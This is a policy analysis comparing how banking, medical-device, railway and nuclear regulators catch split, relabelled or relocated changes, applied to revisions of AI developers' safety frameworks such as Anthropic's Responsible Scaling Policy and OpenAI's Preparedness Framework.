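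American tax courts face the same problem when taxpayers split a transaction into several steps to pay less tax. Under the step transaction doctrine, a court can tax the steps as a single transaction, and courts have used three tests to decide when to do so. They may ask whether the taxpayer was already bound to take the later steps when it took the first, whether the early steps would have been pointless without the later ones, or whether the taxpayer intended the end result from the start. A contract can settle whether the taxpayer was bound, but a court needs evidence of the taxpayer's plans to establish intent.

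### Changes that happen close together

Large European banks often use their own statistical models to rate the risk of their loans. The less risk a model shows, the less capital the bank has to hold, so changing the model can save a lot of money. The models produce a figure called risk-weighted exposure, which is roughly the amount at stake adjusted for risk.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) requires a bank to get its supervisor's permission for a change that cuts this figure by at least 15% for the loans the model covers, or by at least 1.5% for the whole bank. Certain listed types of change need permission whatever their size. The bank must notify the supervisor two months before a change that cuts the figure for the model's loans by at least 5%. It can report most smaller changes afterwards, once a year.

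A bank that wanted an 18% cut could therefore make four changes of 4.9% each and report them all after the fact. The regulation forbids this with a rule that a material change "shall not be split into several changes or extensions of lower materiality". Another clause requires banks to choose the higher category when in doubt. Neither clause mentions intent, so a supervisor does not have to show that the bank was trying to avoid review. But the regulation contains no test for telling one split change from four separate ones.

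The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts such rules, proposed an answer twelve years later. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026), which needed the Commission's endorsement before it could become law, would require banks to combine modifications to the same rating system if they are of the same nature, whenever they happen, or if they are of different kinds but happen simultaneously. For example, a bank that changes how it accounts for money recovered from collateral has made one change, even if it applies the new method to some types of collateral first and others later.

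An exception applies to changes that a bank needs more than a year to introduce. If introducing such a change in phases is more effective and efficient, the bank may measure each phase against the thresholds separately. It must notify the supervisor of its phased plan, however, so the supervisor can at least see what the phases will lead to.

Nuclear operators also make changes in phases, for instance by installing equipment during one shutdown and wiring it up during the next. The NRC expects them to review the half-finished state as well. A similar rule would help if an AI developer deleted a safeguard in one revision and promised a replacement in the next, because the reviewer would have to judge the framework as it stood in between.

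The rule on simultaneous changes has a weakness that the NRC's ban on lumping avoids. Suppose a bank makes two unrelated changes to a model at once, one that raises its risk-weighted exposure by 10% and one that lowers it by 20%. The second change would need permission by itself, but the combined 12% cut is below the 15% threshold. The wording of the draft seems to allow this, although a supervisor could object that it defeats the purpose of the rule.

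A bank can also spread one change across several models. Suppose three models each cover a fifth of a bank's exposure, and a new method cuts the figure for each by 7%. The bank's total falls by 4.2%, almost three times the 1.5% threshold. But the EBA would have the bank compare each model's 1.4% effect with the threshold separately, so the bank wouldn't need permission. It would have to give two months' notice, during which the supervisor could reclassify the change. The EBA considered adding the effects together, and the main argument for keeping them separate was to reduce the burden on banks.

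That burden explains much of the draft. Supervisors had received so many requests to approve model changes that they had less time for their own investigations. Banks and industry groups told the EBA that some approvals had taken several years. The EBA responded by shortening the list of changes that need permission regardless of size. Some respondents wanted it to go further and require permission only if a change both crossed a numerical threshold and fitted a description on the list. The EBA declined because it thought supervisors should generally review any large fall in the figure, even one that fitted no description.

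### Everything since the last approval

Many medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a filing in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The manufacturer must file again before selling a modified version if the modification "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or makes a major change to its intended use.

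The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change to an Existing Device* (2017) tells manufacturers to compare each modified device with the one in their most recently cleared 510(k). Manufacturers may have made several changes since then without filing, but with this baseline the changes count together, and manufacturers should file once the cumulative effect is large enough.

Suppose a company makes a catheter slightly stiffer by switching to a new plastic. A year later it thickens the wall, and two years after that it adopts a sterilisation method that hardens the plastic. Each version is only a little stiffer than the one before, but the last may be stiff enough to injure a patient in a way the originally cleared version could not. The company should then file, even if the three changes were unrelated and nobody planned the result.

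The FDA also handles simultaneous changes better than the European draft. A manufacturer should assess each change "separately, as well as in aggregate", which discourages both splitting and lumping. When it files, it should also describe earlier changes that did not need a filing, if the original 510(k) would have covered such details. For example, the new filing should mention a reworded warning but not a different resistor on a circuit board. The same requirement for AI safety frameworks would make it harder to get an unexamined clause into a new anchor version as part of a larger approval.

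A manufacturer that makes a change to improve safety significantly will probably have to file, because the change could clearly affect safety. A manufacturer without that intention still has to assess what its change might do.

The FDA first tried to replace its 1997 guidance in 2011, but manufacturers claimed that the new draft would increase the number of filings exponentially. Congress withdrew the draft by legislation the following year, which the law firm Sidley (2017) called an extraordinary move. According to the National Law Review, Congress told the agency to start over after an uproar. The FDA issued the final version in 2017 and presented it as a clarification of existing policy. Its recommendations are not binding, although the regulation behind them is.

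European railways have a less exact version of the same idea. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), a company that wants to make a change affecting safety decides for itself, by expert judgement, whether the change is significant. It considers how bad a failure could be, how novel and complex the change is, and whether it could monitor or reverse the change. It also considers "additionality", which means taking into account "all recent safety-related changes" to the same system that it did not judge significant.

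For example, a company might shorten the warning time at a level crossing, then fit a new type of sensor, then raise the speed of trains on the line. It could reasonably call each change insignificant and just record its reasons. But at the third change, it has to consider all three together. If they add up to a significant change, it must carry out a full risk assessment, and an independent body must examine the result.

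The regulation doesn't define "recent", so a company could space out its changes and argue that the earlier ones no longer count. The regulation's recitals, which explain it but impose no duties, make that argument harder. They refer to every safety-related change to the same part of the railway since the last full risk assessment, or since the regulation came into force if that was later. On this reading, the last full assessment is the baseline, as the last cleared device is for the FDA.

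### Which rules need proof of intent

The rules differ in what a reviewer would have to establish before treating several changes as one.

| Changes count as one if they | Examples | What the reviewer must establish | How a company can avoid the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depend on each other or serve one purpose | Nuclear plants, air permits, tax | A practical link, or a common plan | Make each change workable alone, or give each its own reason |
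| Happen close together | Simultaneous changes in the European bank draft, the three-year presumption for air permits | Dates | Wait |
| All follow the last approval | Medical devices, railways | What has changed since then | Get a lenient reviewer to approve a new reference point |

Only a test of common purpose needs proof of intent. A reviewer can establish dependence by checking whether one change works without the other. The European bank draft's rule about modifications of the same nature is also a test of relatedness, and the reviewer applies it by looking at what the bank changed, without considering the bank's reasons.

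Purpose is a particularly poor test for AI safety frameworks, since outsiders rarely see evidence of a developer's intentions. A reviewer could use the reasons a developer publishes with its revisions, but developers would soon learn to give a different reason for each change.

### Adapting the rules to a safety framework

Each kind of rule can become one sentence in a screening test:

- **Relatedness:** If one change would have less effect without another, the reviewer judges the two together as well as separately.
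- **Time:** The reviewer adds up all the changes to the same commitment over the past twelve months.
- **Reference point:** The reviewer compares the new text with the anchor version, and sends it to full review if everything that has changed since then, taken together, would have needed one.

The relatedness sentence would not catch the thirteen one-week delays to testing, because each delay works without the others. The time sentence would catch the second delay if it came within a year of the first, and the comparison with the anchor version would catch it regardless of timing.

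None of the three sentences fully covers version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, because the changes that could weaken outside scrutiny are independent and concern different commitments. Comparing version 3.4 with the anchor version would include them all, but a lenient reviewer might let the revision's new disclosure duty offset them. The FDA's instruction to assess changes both separately and in aggregate would prevent that, and it is probably the most useful rule to borrow from these industries.

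Even though no regulator approved developers' original frameworks, a screening test could use a developer's first published framework as the anchor until a version passes full review. The FDA has a similar rule for medical devices that were on sale before its current system began in 1976. If the agency has not cleared a later version of such a device, the manufacturer compares its changes with the device as it was sold before May 28 of that year.

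A harder problem is that a policy's wording can't be tested the way a device's performance can. An engineer can bend the old and new catheters and record the difference, and a bank can run both versions of a model on the same loans. The FDA tells manufacturers to confirm a decision not to file by running their routine tests, and to reconsider if the results are unexpected. But an AI developer might find out that a new clause in its policy permits more than it expected only when someone relies on it.

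Commitments are also harder to separate than pieces of equipment. A railway company can usually say which changes affected a particular level crossing, but several clauses of a safety framework can affect how thoroughly a developer tests. A rule that adds up changes to "the same commitment" would need a list of which clauses belong together.

The most useful precedents therefore come from how these regulators deal with words and procedures. The FDA says that label changes often raise the hardest questions, because a subtle edit can greatly affect how people use a device. So it looks at what the new label allows. A manufacturer will probably have to file again if it relabels a single-use device as reusable or sells a prescription device over the counter. It probably won't have to if it relabels a reusable device as single-use or drops one of three approved uses.

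The EBA takes a similar approach to how banks check their own models. A bank must give advance notice if it makes these checks "unequivocally" more lenient, for example by removing a test without replacing it, lowering the pass mark or softening the consequences of failure. It can report stricter checks afterwards. Safety frameworks also consist largely of tests, pass marks and consequences, so a screening test could use these criteria almost unchanged.

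The word "unequivocally" would have to be dropped, however, because it would let a developer avoid review whenever it had a plausible argument that a new wording was no weaker than the old one. The banking regulation's rule of putting doubtful cases in the higher category would suit safety frameworks better. But it would send more harmless edits to full review, and the FDA's experience in 2011 suggests that companies would fight it for that reason.

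## How can a substantive change pass as a clarification?

A developer that calls its revision a clarification claims that the new wording is no weaker than the old. This is sometimes true, and a screening test needs a way to check it without relying on the developer.

### What counts as a clarification

A reviewer can judge a revision by comparing what the old and new texts permit. The revision counts as a clarification if it allows no conduct that a reasonable reader would have thought the old text prohibited. Conduct includes omissions, such as skipping a test. A reasonable reader is an outsider who can defend an interpretation using the policy's wording, its definitions and how the company has publicly applied it.

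Suppose a framework says, "We will test every new model before release." Readers could reasonably take "release" to mean use by anyone outside the team that built the model, use by any customer, or availability to the general public.

| Who uses the untested model | "Release" means leaving the team | "Release" means reaching a customer | "Release" means reaching the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's other staff | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
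| A few trial customers | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| The general public | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The company then changes the sentence to "before general release to the public" and says that this is what it meant all along. That may be true, but some readers reasonably believed that the company would keep untested models away from its own staff and trial customers, and now it doesn't have to. The revision therefore weakens the policy relative to its strictest reasonable reading. Choosing the middle meaning would also have weakened it, though by less.

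Sometimes neither of two reasonable readings is stricter than the other. If a company promises to test its "largest" model every three months, one reader may think of the model that took the most computing power to train, and another of the model with the most parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). When these are different models, each reading forbids something that the other allows. A revision is a clarification only if everything the new text permits was permitted under both readings. Here the new text would have to require testing both models, so a revision that names only one of them is a weakening.

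Requiring the company to test both models is demanding, because perhaps nobody thought it had promised to. The alternative is to let the company choose between the readings after learning which model is more awkward to test.

Many revisions would still pass. For example, Anthropic stated in version 3.1 of its policy that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. It said this was already true under version 3.0, and it would be hard to read the earlier text as forbidding extra caution.

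### What Anthropic has called clarification

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes changes as clarifying in its entries for four versions, but some of those changes fit the description better than others.

Two headings in the entry for version 2.0 begin with "Clarified". Under the first, Anthropic removed the commitment on scaled attacks and distillation, on the grounds that the models concerned had not reached potentially harmful capabilities. That may be a good reason to drop a commitment, but a company wouldn't need such a reason if it were only explaining what the commitment meant.

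The second heading concerns trusted users. Anthropic still required systems open to everyone to pass intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to break the safeguards. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted customers, it would "instead" require access controls and monitoring, so that safeguards could vary with the setting. The word "instead" suggests that the earlier text had required red-teaming in those cases too.

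When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance that October, it described a case where a strict and a lenient reading of its policy conflicted. The first version of the policy had specified placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously. Anthropic replaced them with tasks it considered better, although the policy "could be interpreted" as requiring a policy revision first. The company listed this among the instances where it had fallen short of the full letter of the policy. Version 2.0 then stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each one. This resolved the ambiguity by explicitly allowing what a strict reader would have thought the first version prohibited.

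In the same review, Anthropic said that version 2.0 lengthened the testing interval and cleared up its "ambiguous definition". Doubling the interval is a substantive change, even though defining it more precisely can be a clarification.

According to the changelog, version 2.1 "clarifies" which thresholds would require stronger safeguards. In the same version, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level's tests in advance, which it considered needlessly complex. In the notice on its website, Anthropic calls the updates minor and mentions the new promise to reconsider the thresholds, but not the old promise that it replaced.

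The two descriptions of version 3.1 conflict more clearly. According to the website, neither of two minor updates would "significantly change the substance of the policy". The changelog lists "some substantive changes" to the automated-research threshold, meant to better reflect Anthropic's intent. It also lists a third change, to how the company uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, which the website doesn't mention separately.

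The "clarification" label is harder to judge in version 3.4. Anthropic says this version "clarifies" that outside reviewers can divide a Risk Report between them. But a reader could reasonably have expected at least one reviewer to see the whole report, because a reviewer who sees only the security section can't notice if it contradicts the misuse section. On the strict reading, the change weakens the policy, though it may be a sensible way to handle sensitive material.

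Outsiders can check these labels because Anthropic keeps a changelog and leaves old versions of its policy online. Anthropic is mostly candid in the entries and usually gives reasons. But if a reviewer had sorted the revisions by their headings, several would have gone ahead without full review.

### OpenAI and the testing of fine-tuned models

OpenAI updated its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, and the changes that drew the most attention were made openly. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company would stop assessing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It planned to address that risk through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used the models. It would also consider releasing models it judged high-risk if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, whereas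 it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed to a less prominent change. He said the updated framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models that a developer has trained further for a particular purpose. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote. He also said he was happy overall to see the update, which had probably taken a lot of work and "wasn't strictly required".

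Adler objected both to the change and to how little OpenAI had said about it. The definition by effect covers the first objection. If the old framework required those tests and the new one doesn't, the company can now release a fine-tuned model untested, so the revision is a weakening whatever anyone calls it. The second objection matters for the procedure, because a reviewer who starts from the developer's summary of a revision can assess only the changes the developer chose to mention.

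A company can also relabel a model without revising its policy. In the same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models. A screening test for revisions wouldn't catch this unless the company had changed its definition of "frontier".

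### The replacement steam generators at San Onofre

A similar dispute over a label at San Onofre, a nuclear plant in California, led to years of official inquiries. Each of the plant's two reactors had two steam generators, huge heat exchangers in which water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils other water into steam. The tubes also keep the radioactive reactor water out of the steam. By the early 2000s the tubes were wearing out, and the operator, Southern California Edison, planned to replace all four generators for about $680 million.

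In January 2012, engineers from Edison and the manufacturer, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, described the project in *Improving like for like RSGs*, published in Nuclear Engineering International. They wrote that the "major premise" was to do the work under 10 CFR 50.59, without prior approval from the NRC. They therefore designed the new generators as "in-kind" replacements in form, fit and function, but never meant them to be duplicates. They used a different alloy, removed a central support to make room for more tubes, and redesigned the parts that held the tubes steady. Each new generator had 9,727 tubes, up from 9,350, and weighed almost 24 tons more.

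On January 31, 2012, a tube leaked in one of Unit 3's generators, which had been running for about 11 months. Inspectors found tubes rubbing against each other, and also found unexpected wear in Unit 2, whose generators were about two years old. The leak exposed the public to a tiny fraction of the permitted dose of radiation, but neither reactor ran again, and Edison announced in June 2013 that it was closing both.

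Edison had followed the usual route. By 2014, 53 of the 65 American plants with steam generators had replaced them under the same rule, and only six had done so after a licence amendment. Edison's engineers had screened the change and found three matters that needed a written evaluation, all concerning methods of calculation. They marked the seven criteria for physical changes as not applicable and concluded that the new methods did not require an amendment. Edison went ahead on its own authority, except for some changes to the plant's technical specifications. NRC inspectors sampled the paperwork for Unit 2 in 2009 and raised no objection.

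The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Inspector General Report on San Onofre failure and CFR50.59* (2014) was much more critical. Its investigators compared Edison's screening with the plant's safety analysis report and found at least 14 changes in calculation methods that the screening didn't list. NRC experts also criticised Edison's unsupported statements, such as its claim that the new materials were "a vast improvement". The Inspector General concluded that there was "no assurance" that the NRC had been right to accept the replacement without an amendment.

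The investigators also found that the NRC had read the rule leniently. The rule lets an operator switch to a new method without approval if the NRC has already approved that method "for the intended application". After the leak, NRC inspectors accepted one of Edison's changes of method because the agency had approved the new method for "similar" applications at other plants.

Senior officials gave the investigators conflicting answers. The former head of the NRC's regional office called the generators "basically unlicensable" and thought that an amendment review would have prompted good questions about the design. He said of an operator's evaluations in general that "if they say the right things, it will pass 50.59". The acting director of reactor regulation said he could not tell whether Edison had needed an amendment.

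The NRC's staff defended the rule in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015). They said the tubes wore out because of a design error that nobody had recognised, so Edison could not have considered it in its evaluation. They also pointed out that the rule was never meant for checking designs. That October, the NRC's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* held that Edison's conclusion was consistent with the rule. It found one minor violation, over how Edison had justified a change of computer program, and held that the Inspector General's other points needed no further work.

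But six months later, the NRC (2016) told operators that Edison should have evaluated the 14 unlisted changes. It added that some of the approvals Edison had cited for the new program were contractors' research reports, which "do not constitute NRC approval". No inspector had pursued the 14 changes, because the issue arose after Edison had decided to close the plant.

Both sides therefore accept that the paperwork had gaps. The Inspector General concluded that nobody could be sure whether Edison had needed an amendment, while the staff considered it settled that Edison had not. The 2016 notice makes the staff's position harder to defend, since any of the 14 changes might have required approval, though possibly none did. The staff have a stronger case on what caused the leak. A better screening would have sent the design to the NRC, but the reviewers there might also have missed the error.

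The wish to avoid review may also have affected the engineering. KPBS, a public broadcaster in San Diego, reported Mitsubishi's claim that it had known of design flaws before installation and wanted to fix them, but held back partly because Edison thought the changes might make a licence amendment harder to avoid. Mitsubishi was facing demands for compensation, so it had an obvious reason to share the blame. An Edison executive seems to have had doubts about the label much earlier. *SONGS Shutdown not due to ASLB and Public hearings* (Hawkins, 2013), an email to the NRC from a critic of the plant, quotes a 2004 letter in which the executive told Mitsubishi that the old and new generators "aren't like-for-like replacements". According to the same email, Edison later answered that the rule contains no such term.

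That answer was correct, but it doesn't help Edison much, because the test under the rule is how the change affects the accidents, malfunctions and calculations in the safety report. Whether a replacement is "in-kind" isn't part of that test either.

### Taking the label away

In a screening test, the reviewer can ignore the drafters' label for a revision. The reviewer gets the complete old and new texts without the changelog or the announcement, lists every difference, and decides what each one permits. The reviewer reads the developer's explanation only after finishing this list. Any listed change that the developer left out deserves a closer look.

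One of the inspectors at San Onofre described a similar method, in which he would search the safety report for every mention of steam generators and compare the results with the operator's list. He did not remember looking at the section that contained the 14 methods. It was roughly his second inspection of this kind, and he had spent only two or three days on the package. So the method requires enough time as well as a rule, and that time is easier to provide for a twenty-page framework than for a nuclear plant.

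A reviewer who works alone may still guess what the developer wants to hear, or may happen to share the developer's interpretation. It is safer to use several readers, with one group reading only the old text and another only the new. Both groups could answer the same questions about what the policy allows the company to do. Readers who see only one version wouldn't know which answers would make the revision look harmless.

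The number of readers matters because the strict reading may be a minority view. If one reasonable reader in five holds it, a group of five has a 67% chance of including at least one such reader, and a group of ten has an 89% chance. Some readers will also make mistakes. If each has a 3% chance of seeing a prohibition that isn't there, and a single objection is enough to send the revision to full review, ten readers will raise a false alarm 26% of the time. Requiring two objections cuts that to about 3%, but it also cuts the chance of catching a real weakening from 89% to 62%. It is better to accept a single objection if the reader can point to the words that support it.

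### Fixed scenarios

Readers give more comparable answers about concrete cases than about whole policies. People other than the drafters could write a set of scenarios before any revision appears, then check whether the old and new texts each allow the conduct in each scenario. The revision would go to full review if any answer changes from "forbidden" or "unclear" to "allowed". A change from "forbidden" to "unclear" should count too, because the developer could later interpret the unclear text leniently.

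Here is how five scenarios might have worked on Anthropic's revisions, going by the company's own descriptions of what it changed:

| Scenario | Revision | Old text | New text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company leaves models under the lower security standard unprotected against distillation | 2.0 | Forbidden | Allowed | Full review |
| It develops models at one safety level before defining the tests for the next | 2.1 | Forbidden | Allowed | Full review |
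| AI doubles researchers' productivity but not the pace of progress, and the company treats the threshold as not met | 3.1 | Unclear | Allowed | Full review |
| It pauses development in a situation the policy doesn't mention | 3.1 | Allowed | Allowed | Passes |
| Two outside reviewers each read half of a Risk Report | 3.4 | Unclear | Allowed | Full review |

The third row assumes that nothing else about the company's models meets the threshold. The entry in that row and the last is "unclear" because Anthropic itself said it was clarifying the text. A developer that claims to be resolving an ambiguity concedes that the old text had more than one reasonable reading, so it can't also claim that the strict reading was never available.

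Scenarios only catch changes that their writers anticipated. A developer that knows the scenarios can also word a revision to pass them. The reviewers could keep some scenarios unpublished and write a new one for every clause that a revision touches. They would still need the complete list of differences, because a scenario about testing won't reveal that a reporting duty has disappeared.

### A closed list of harmless edits

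Correcting a typo or updating a job title doesn't need to be tested against scenarios. A screening test can list the kinds of edit that pass without review and send all others to the reviewers. The developer would then have to show that an edit fits one of the listed kinds, and "clarification" would not be on the list.

US nuclear rules come close to this for quality assurance programmes, the procedures an operator uses to check its own work. Under eCFR's *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information*, an operator may change its programme without approval if the change doesn't reduce its commitments. The rule lists six kinds of change that never count as reductions. For example, an operator may adopt a newer standard that the NRC has approved, replace specific job titles with generic ones that clearly show what the position does, or delete text that duplicates a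 standard it is already committed to. It may also reorganise its staff if the people who check quality keep their authority and their independence from cost and schedule.

Most of these entries have a condition that an outsider can verify. For example, an operator can remove a passage as redundant only if the same duty appears in a standard that binds the operator. An AI developer's list could work the same way, and might cover corrected spelling, updated links, and a new name for a team whose powers stay the same.

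Besides the six entries on its list, the nuclear rule exempts "administrative improvements and clarifications", along with spelling, punctuation and editorial items. An operator could try to use that phrase to loosen a commitment. The general ban on reducing commitments ought to prevent this, but only if somebody checks what the change actually does. A safety framework would be better without the phrase.

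The same regulation is stricter about emergency plans. It defines a reduction in effectiveness by its result, as a change that makes the operator less able to perform an emergency function. To change its plan without approval, the operator has the burden of showing that there is no such reduction, through an analysis that it must keep. It must also report the change within 30 days.

### The cost to honest drafters

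All of this makes honest clarification more burdensome. A company that discovers an ambiguity in its framework and fixes it openly may face a full review, while one that keeps quiet can follow the lenient reading for years. After its compliance review in 2024, Anthropic said it intended to "proactively clarify policy ambiguities", and it would be perverse to punish that. If Mitsubishi's account of San Onofre is right, the prospect of a review can even discourage a company from fixing something it knows is wrong.

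A company can always clarify an ambiguous sentence towards the stricter reading without a full review. It needs a full review only when it wants to resolve the ambiguity in its own favour, which is when outsiders have most reason to check. That review can be short because it concerns one disputed sentence, and the reviewers may well agree that the lenient reading is the sensible one.

A company can reduce the burden further by recording what a commitment means when it first writes it. If the original framework had included the phrase "before release, including use by our own staff" or a worked example, readers would have had less to disagree about. Notes published before a dispute are good evidence of a company's intentions. An explanation published with the revision is much weaker evidence, because by then the company knows which meaning it would prefer.

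The incentive to keep quiet is harder to remove. One remedy is to treat reliance on a lenient reading as a revision. A company that changed its tests without revising its policy, as Anthropic did in 2024, would have to record the interpretation it had relied on, and the reviewers would screen that interpretation like any other revision. But outsiders would often have to trust the company to report itself.

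Screening and evaluation need not take much work. The Inspector General found that American reactors each carried out about 475 screenings a year and only about five full evaluations. A framework that changes every month or two would need far fewer of both. But the low ratio of evaluations to screenings is not very reassuring, as San Onofre shows, because a screen that misses changes will also send very few on for evaluation.

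## What happens when commitments move out of the public framework?

If a developer reinterprets a sentence in its framework, outsiders can still read the sentence and object. The developer can avoid that scrutiny by moving the sentence to another document. In the earlier example, the reviewer approved moving the testing schedule to a technical annex because the promise was still in place, and never saw the later edit.

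Whether a move weakens a commitment depends on the document it goes to. Four properties matter:

- whether outsiders can read the commitment
- how firmly it binds the developer
- who may change it
- whether the developer publishes a record of changes

The simple test covers only the first property, what outsiders can see. It should catch a move into a private document, but it won't catch a move to a public web page that one manager can rewrite in an afternoon. The properties also don't always go together, since a confidential contract with a government customer could bind a developer more tightly than its public policy does.

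Anthropic's safety commitments are spread over several documents, which differ on all four properties:

| Document | What outsiders can read | How firmly it binds | Who may change it | Public record of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | All of it | Voluntary | The board, consulting the oversight trust | Changelog and old versions |
| Frontier Compliance Framework | The published text | California law requires Anthropic to follow it | Anthropic | The law requires Anthropic to publish material changes and justify them |
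| Frontier Safety Roadmap | A redacted version | Public goals | Anthropic, with no approval rule in the policy | Numbered log and archive of old goals |
| Risk Reports | A redacted version | Anthropic keeps to the safeguards it describes or reports noteworthy changes | Usually the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Later reports |

### A voluntary policy beside a legal one

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before California's frontier AI transparency law, SB 53, took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply.

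The two documents cover different sets of risks. The Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. In its announcement, Anthropic said the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. The framework sorts models into tiers for each risk and explains how the company approaches safeguards, protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and responds to safety incidents.

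By July 2026, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation to an otherwise almost identical description on its Transparency Hub, which suggests it had expanded the compliance framework. That change would strengthen the framework, but a reviewer could easily have missed it. The page where Anthropic logs changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't even list the framework's publication.

A reviewer who read only the policy could also misjudge a deletion. GovAI noticed that version 3.0 no longer covered radiological and nuclear risks and no longer mentioned cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed as under assessment. Anthropic didn't explain these changes in the policy. But the compliance framework already included all of these risks, so they were still part of the company's published commitments.

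It is harder to establish what Anthropic has promised to do about them. Gallagher, presenting the Midas Project's criticism, calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the policy and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. On that account, the law requires Anthropic to assess a nuclear risk but not to adopt any particular safeguard against it. She argues that this creates a dual-track system, with detailed voluntary commitments and vague legally binding ones. An auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, because the framework "was designed to be easy to pass".

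Anthropic says it keeps two documents because the voluntary policy should reflect what it considers best practice, even where this goes beyond or differs from the law. In version 3.4, Anthropic adds that it wants to keep the policy focused on its most central measures and not expand it to cover every obligation. It also uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, whereas SB 53 defines the term with specific thresholds.

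These reasons are plausible. If a company can be fined for breaking any commitment in its policy, its lawyers will want fewer ambitious commitments. But a developer doesn't strictly need two documents. METR (2025) wrote an example framework for a hypothetical developer that draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for AI models and, to a lesser extent, on the voluntary frameworks. A developer could also keep one document and mark which of its commitments are legally binding.

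When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it wrote that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning transparency practices they had adopted voluntarily. Two months later it dropped its promise to pause. The law didn't prevent this, because the promise was in the voluntary policy and Anthropic dropped it openly. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance even with the legally binding document.

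### What version 3.0 moved

Anthropic had moved detail out of its policy before. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced lists of specific safeguards with broader standards for what the safeguards should achieve. On the same day, Anthropic described its planned safeguards on its website, including 17 groups of security controls. For example, it planned to require several people to authorise access to model weights, and to plant fake weights to detect intruders. Outsiders could read a good deal about these security plans, but Anthropic called the descriptions "non-binding" and had not promised to carry out the plans.

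Version 3.0 went much further, turning some required safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. The clearest example is RAND Security Level 4, a standard for protecting model weights from theft by states. GovAI says the old policy required it for more capable models, while the new one only recommends it.

The old requirement let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection, so GovAI considers all the old commitments conditional in principle. But version 3.0 changed the starting point from a high level of protection to a lower one, which Anthropic will exceed if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because the weaker safeguard then stays in place instead of the stronger one.

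Anthropic also used to promise that once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, the company would make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. In version 3.0, the nearest equivalent is a recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at the new research threshold. GovAI notes that Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis.

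These commitments moved from one column of a table to another within the same document. Outsiders can still read them, the board still approves changes to them, and the changelog still covers them. The move changed only how binding they are, so a test that tracked which document each commitment was in would not have detected it.

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic argued that it might be impossible for one company to meet the higher requirements. It cited RAND's view that the next level up, Security Level 5, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic said that keeping the requirements but defining them loosely enough to make compliance easy would have undermined their intended spirit. Demoting the requirements openly made the change much easier for outsiders to assess.

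GovAI first reacted negatively to the rewrite but became more positive on closer reading. It valued the new Risk Reports because they cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use and explain why the company decided to proceed. No other frontier developer was doing this in a structured way. GovAI also noted that existing safeguards stayed in place, and it welcomed a promise to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard if the cost was comparable.

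GovAI's main worry was that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Anthropic would face less scrutiny for publishing a report that acknowledged high risk and justified the release than for breaking a promise. GovAI also pointed out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It suggested that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level.

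Zvi concluded that from then on there were "no commitments, only statements of intent". That is too strong for current safeguards, since Anthropic still promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as robust as they are today. It is more accurate for the safeguards that more capable models will need.

Anthropic can change the details of the remaining safeguards without revising the policy, provided they stay as robust as before, so a reviewer who compared versions of the policy would not see such changes. Anthropic promises to publish updates in its Risk Reports, but these can be six months apart and can leave out the 30 days before publication. If Anthropic replaced a safeguard just after one report's cut-off, the public might not learn of it for about seven months.

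### Goals that leave the Roadmap

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is the most changeable of the four documents. Zvi guessed that Anthropic had kept it out of the policy "because they get updated a lot", and the log supports this, with twelve entries between April 2 and October 19, 2026. Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because the company can't meet it. Risk Reports must also discuss changes to the Roadmap and any goals the company missed.

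The Roadmap records changes better than the policy itself does. Anthropic's *Previous goals* keeps the old wording of each completed or modified goal, with its target date, its status and the company's reasons. Outsiders can therefore trace where a goal went, although some goals moved to places that aren't public.

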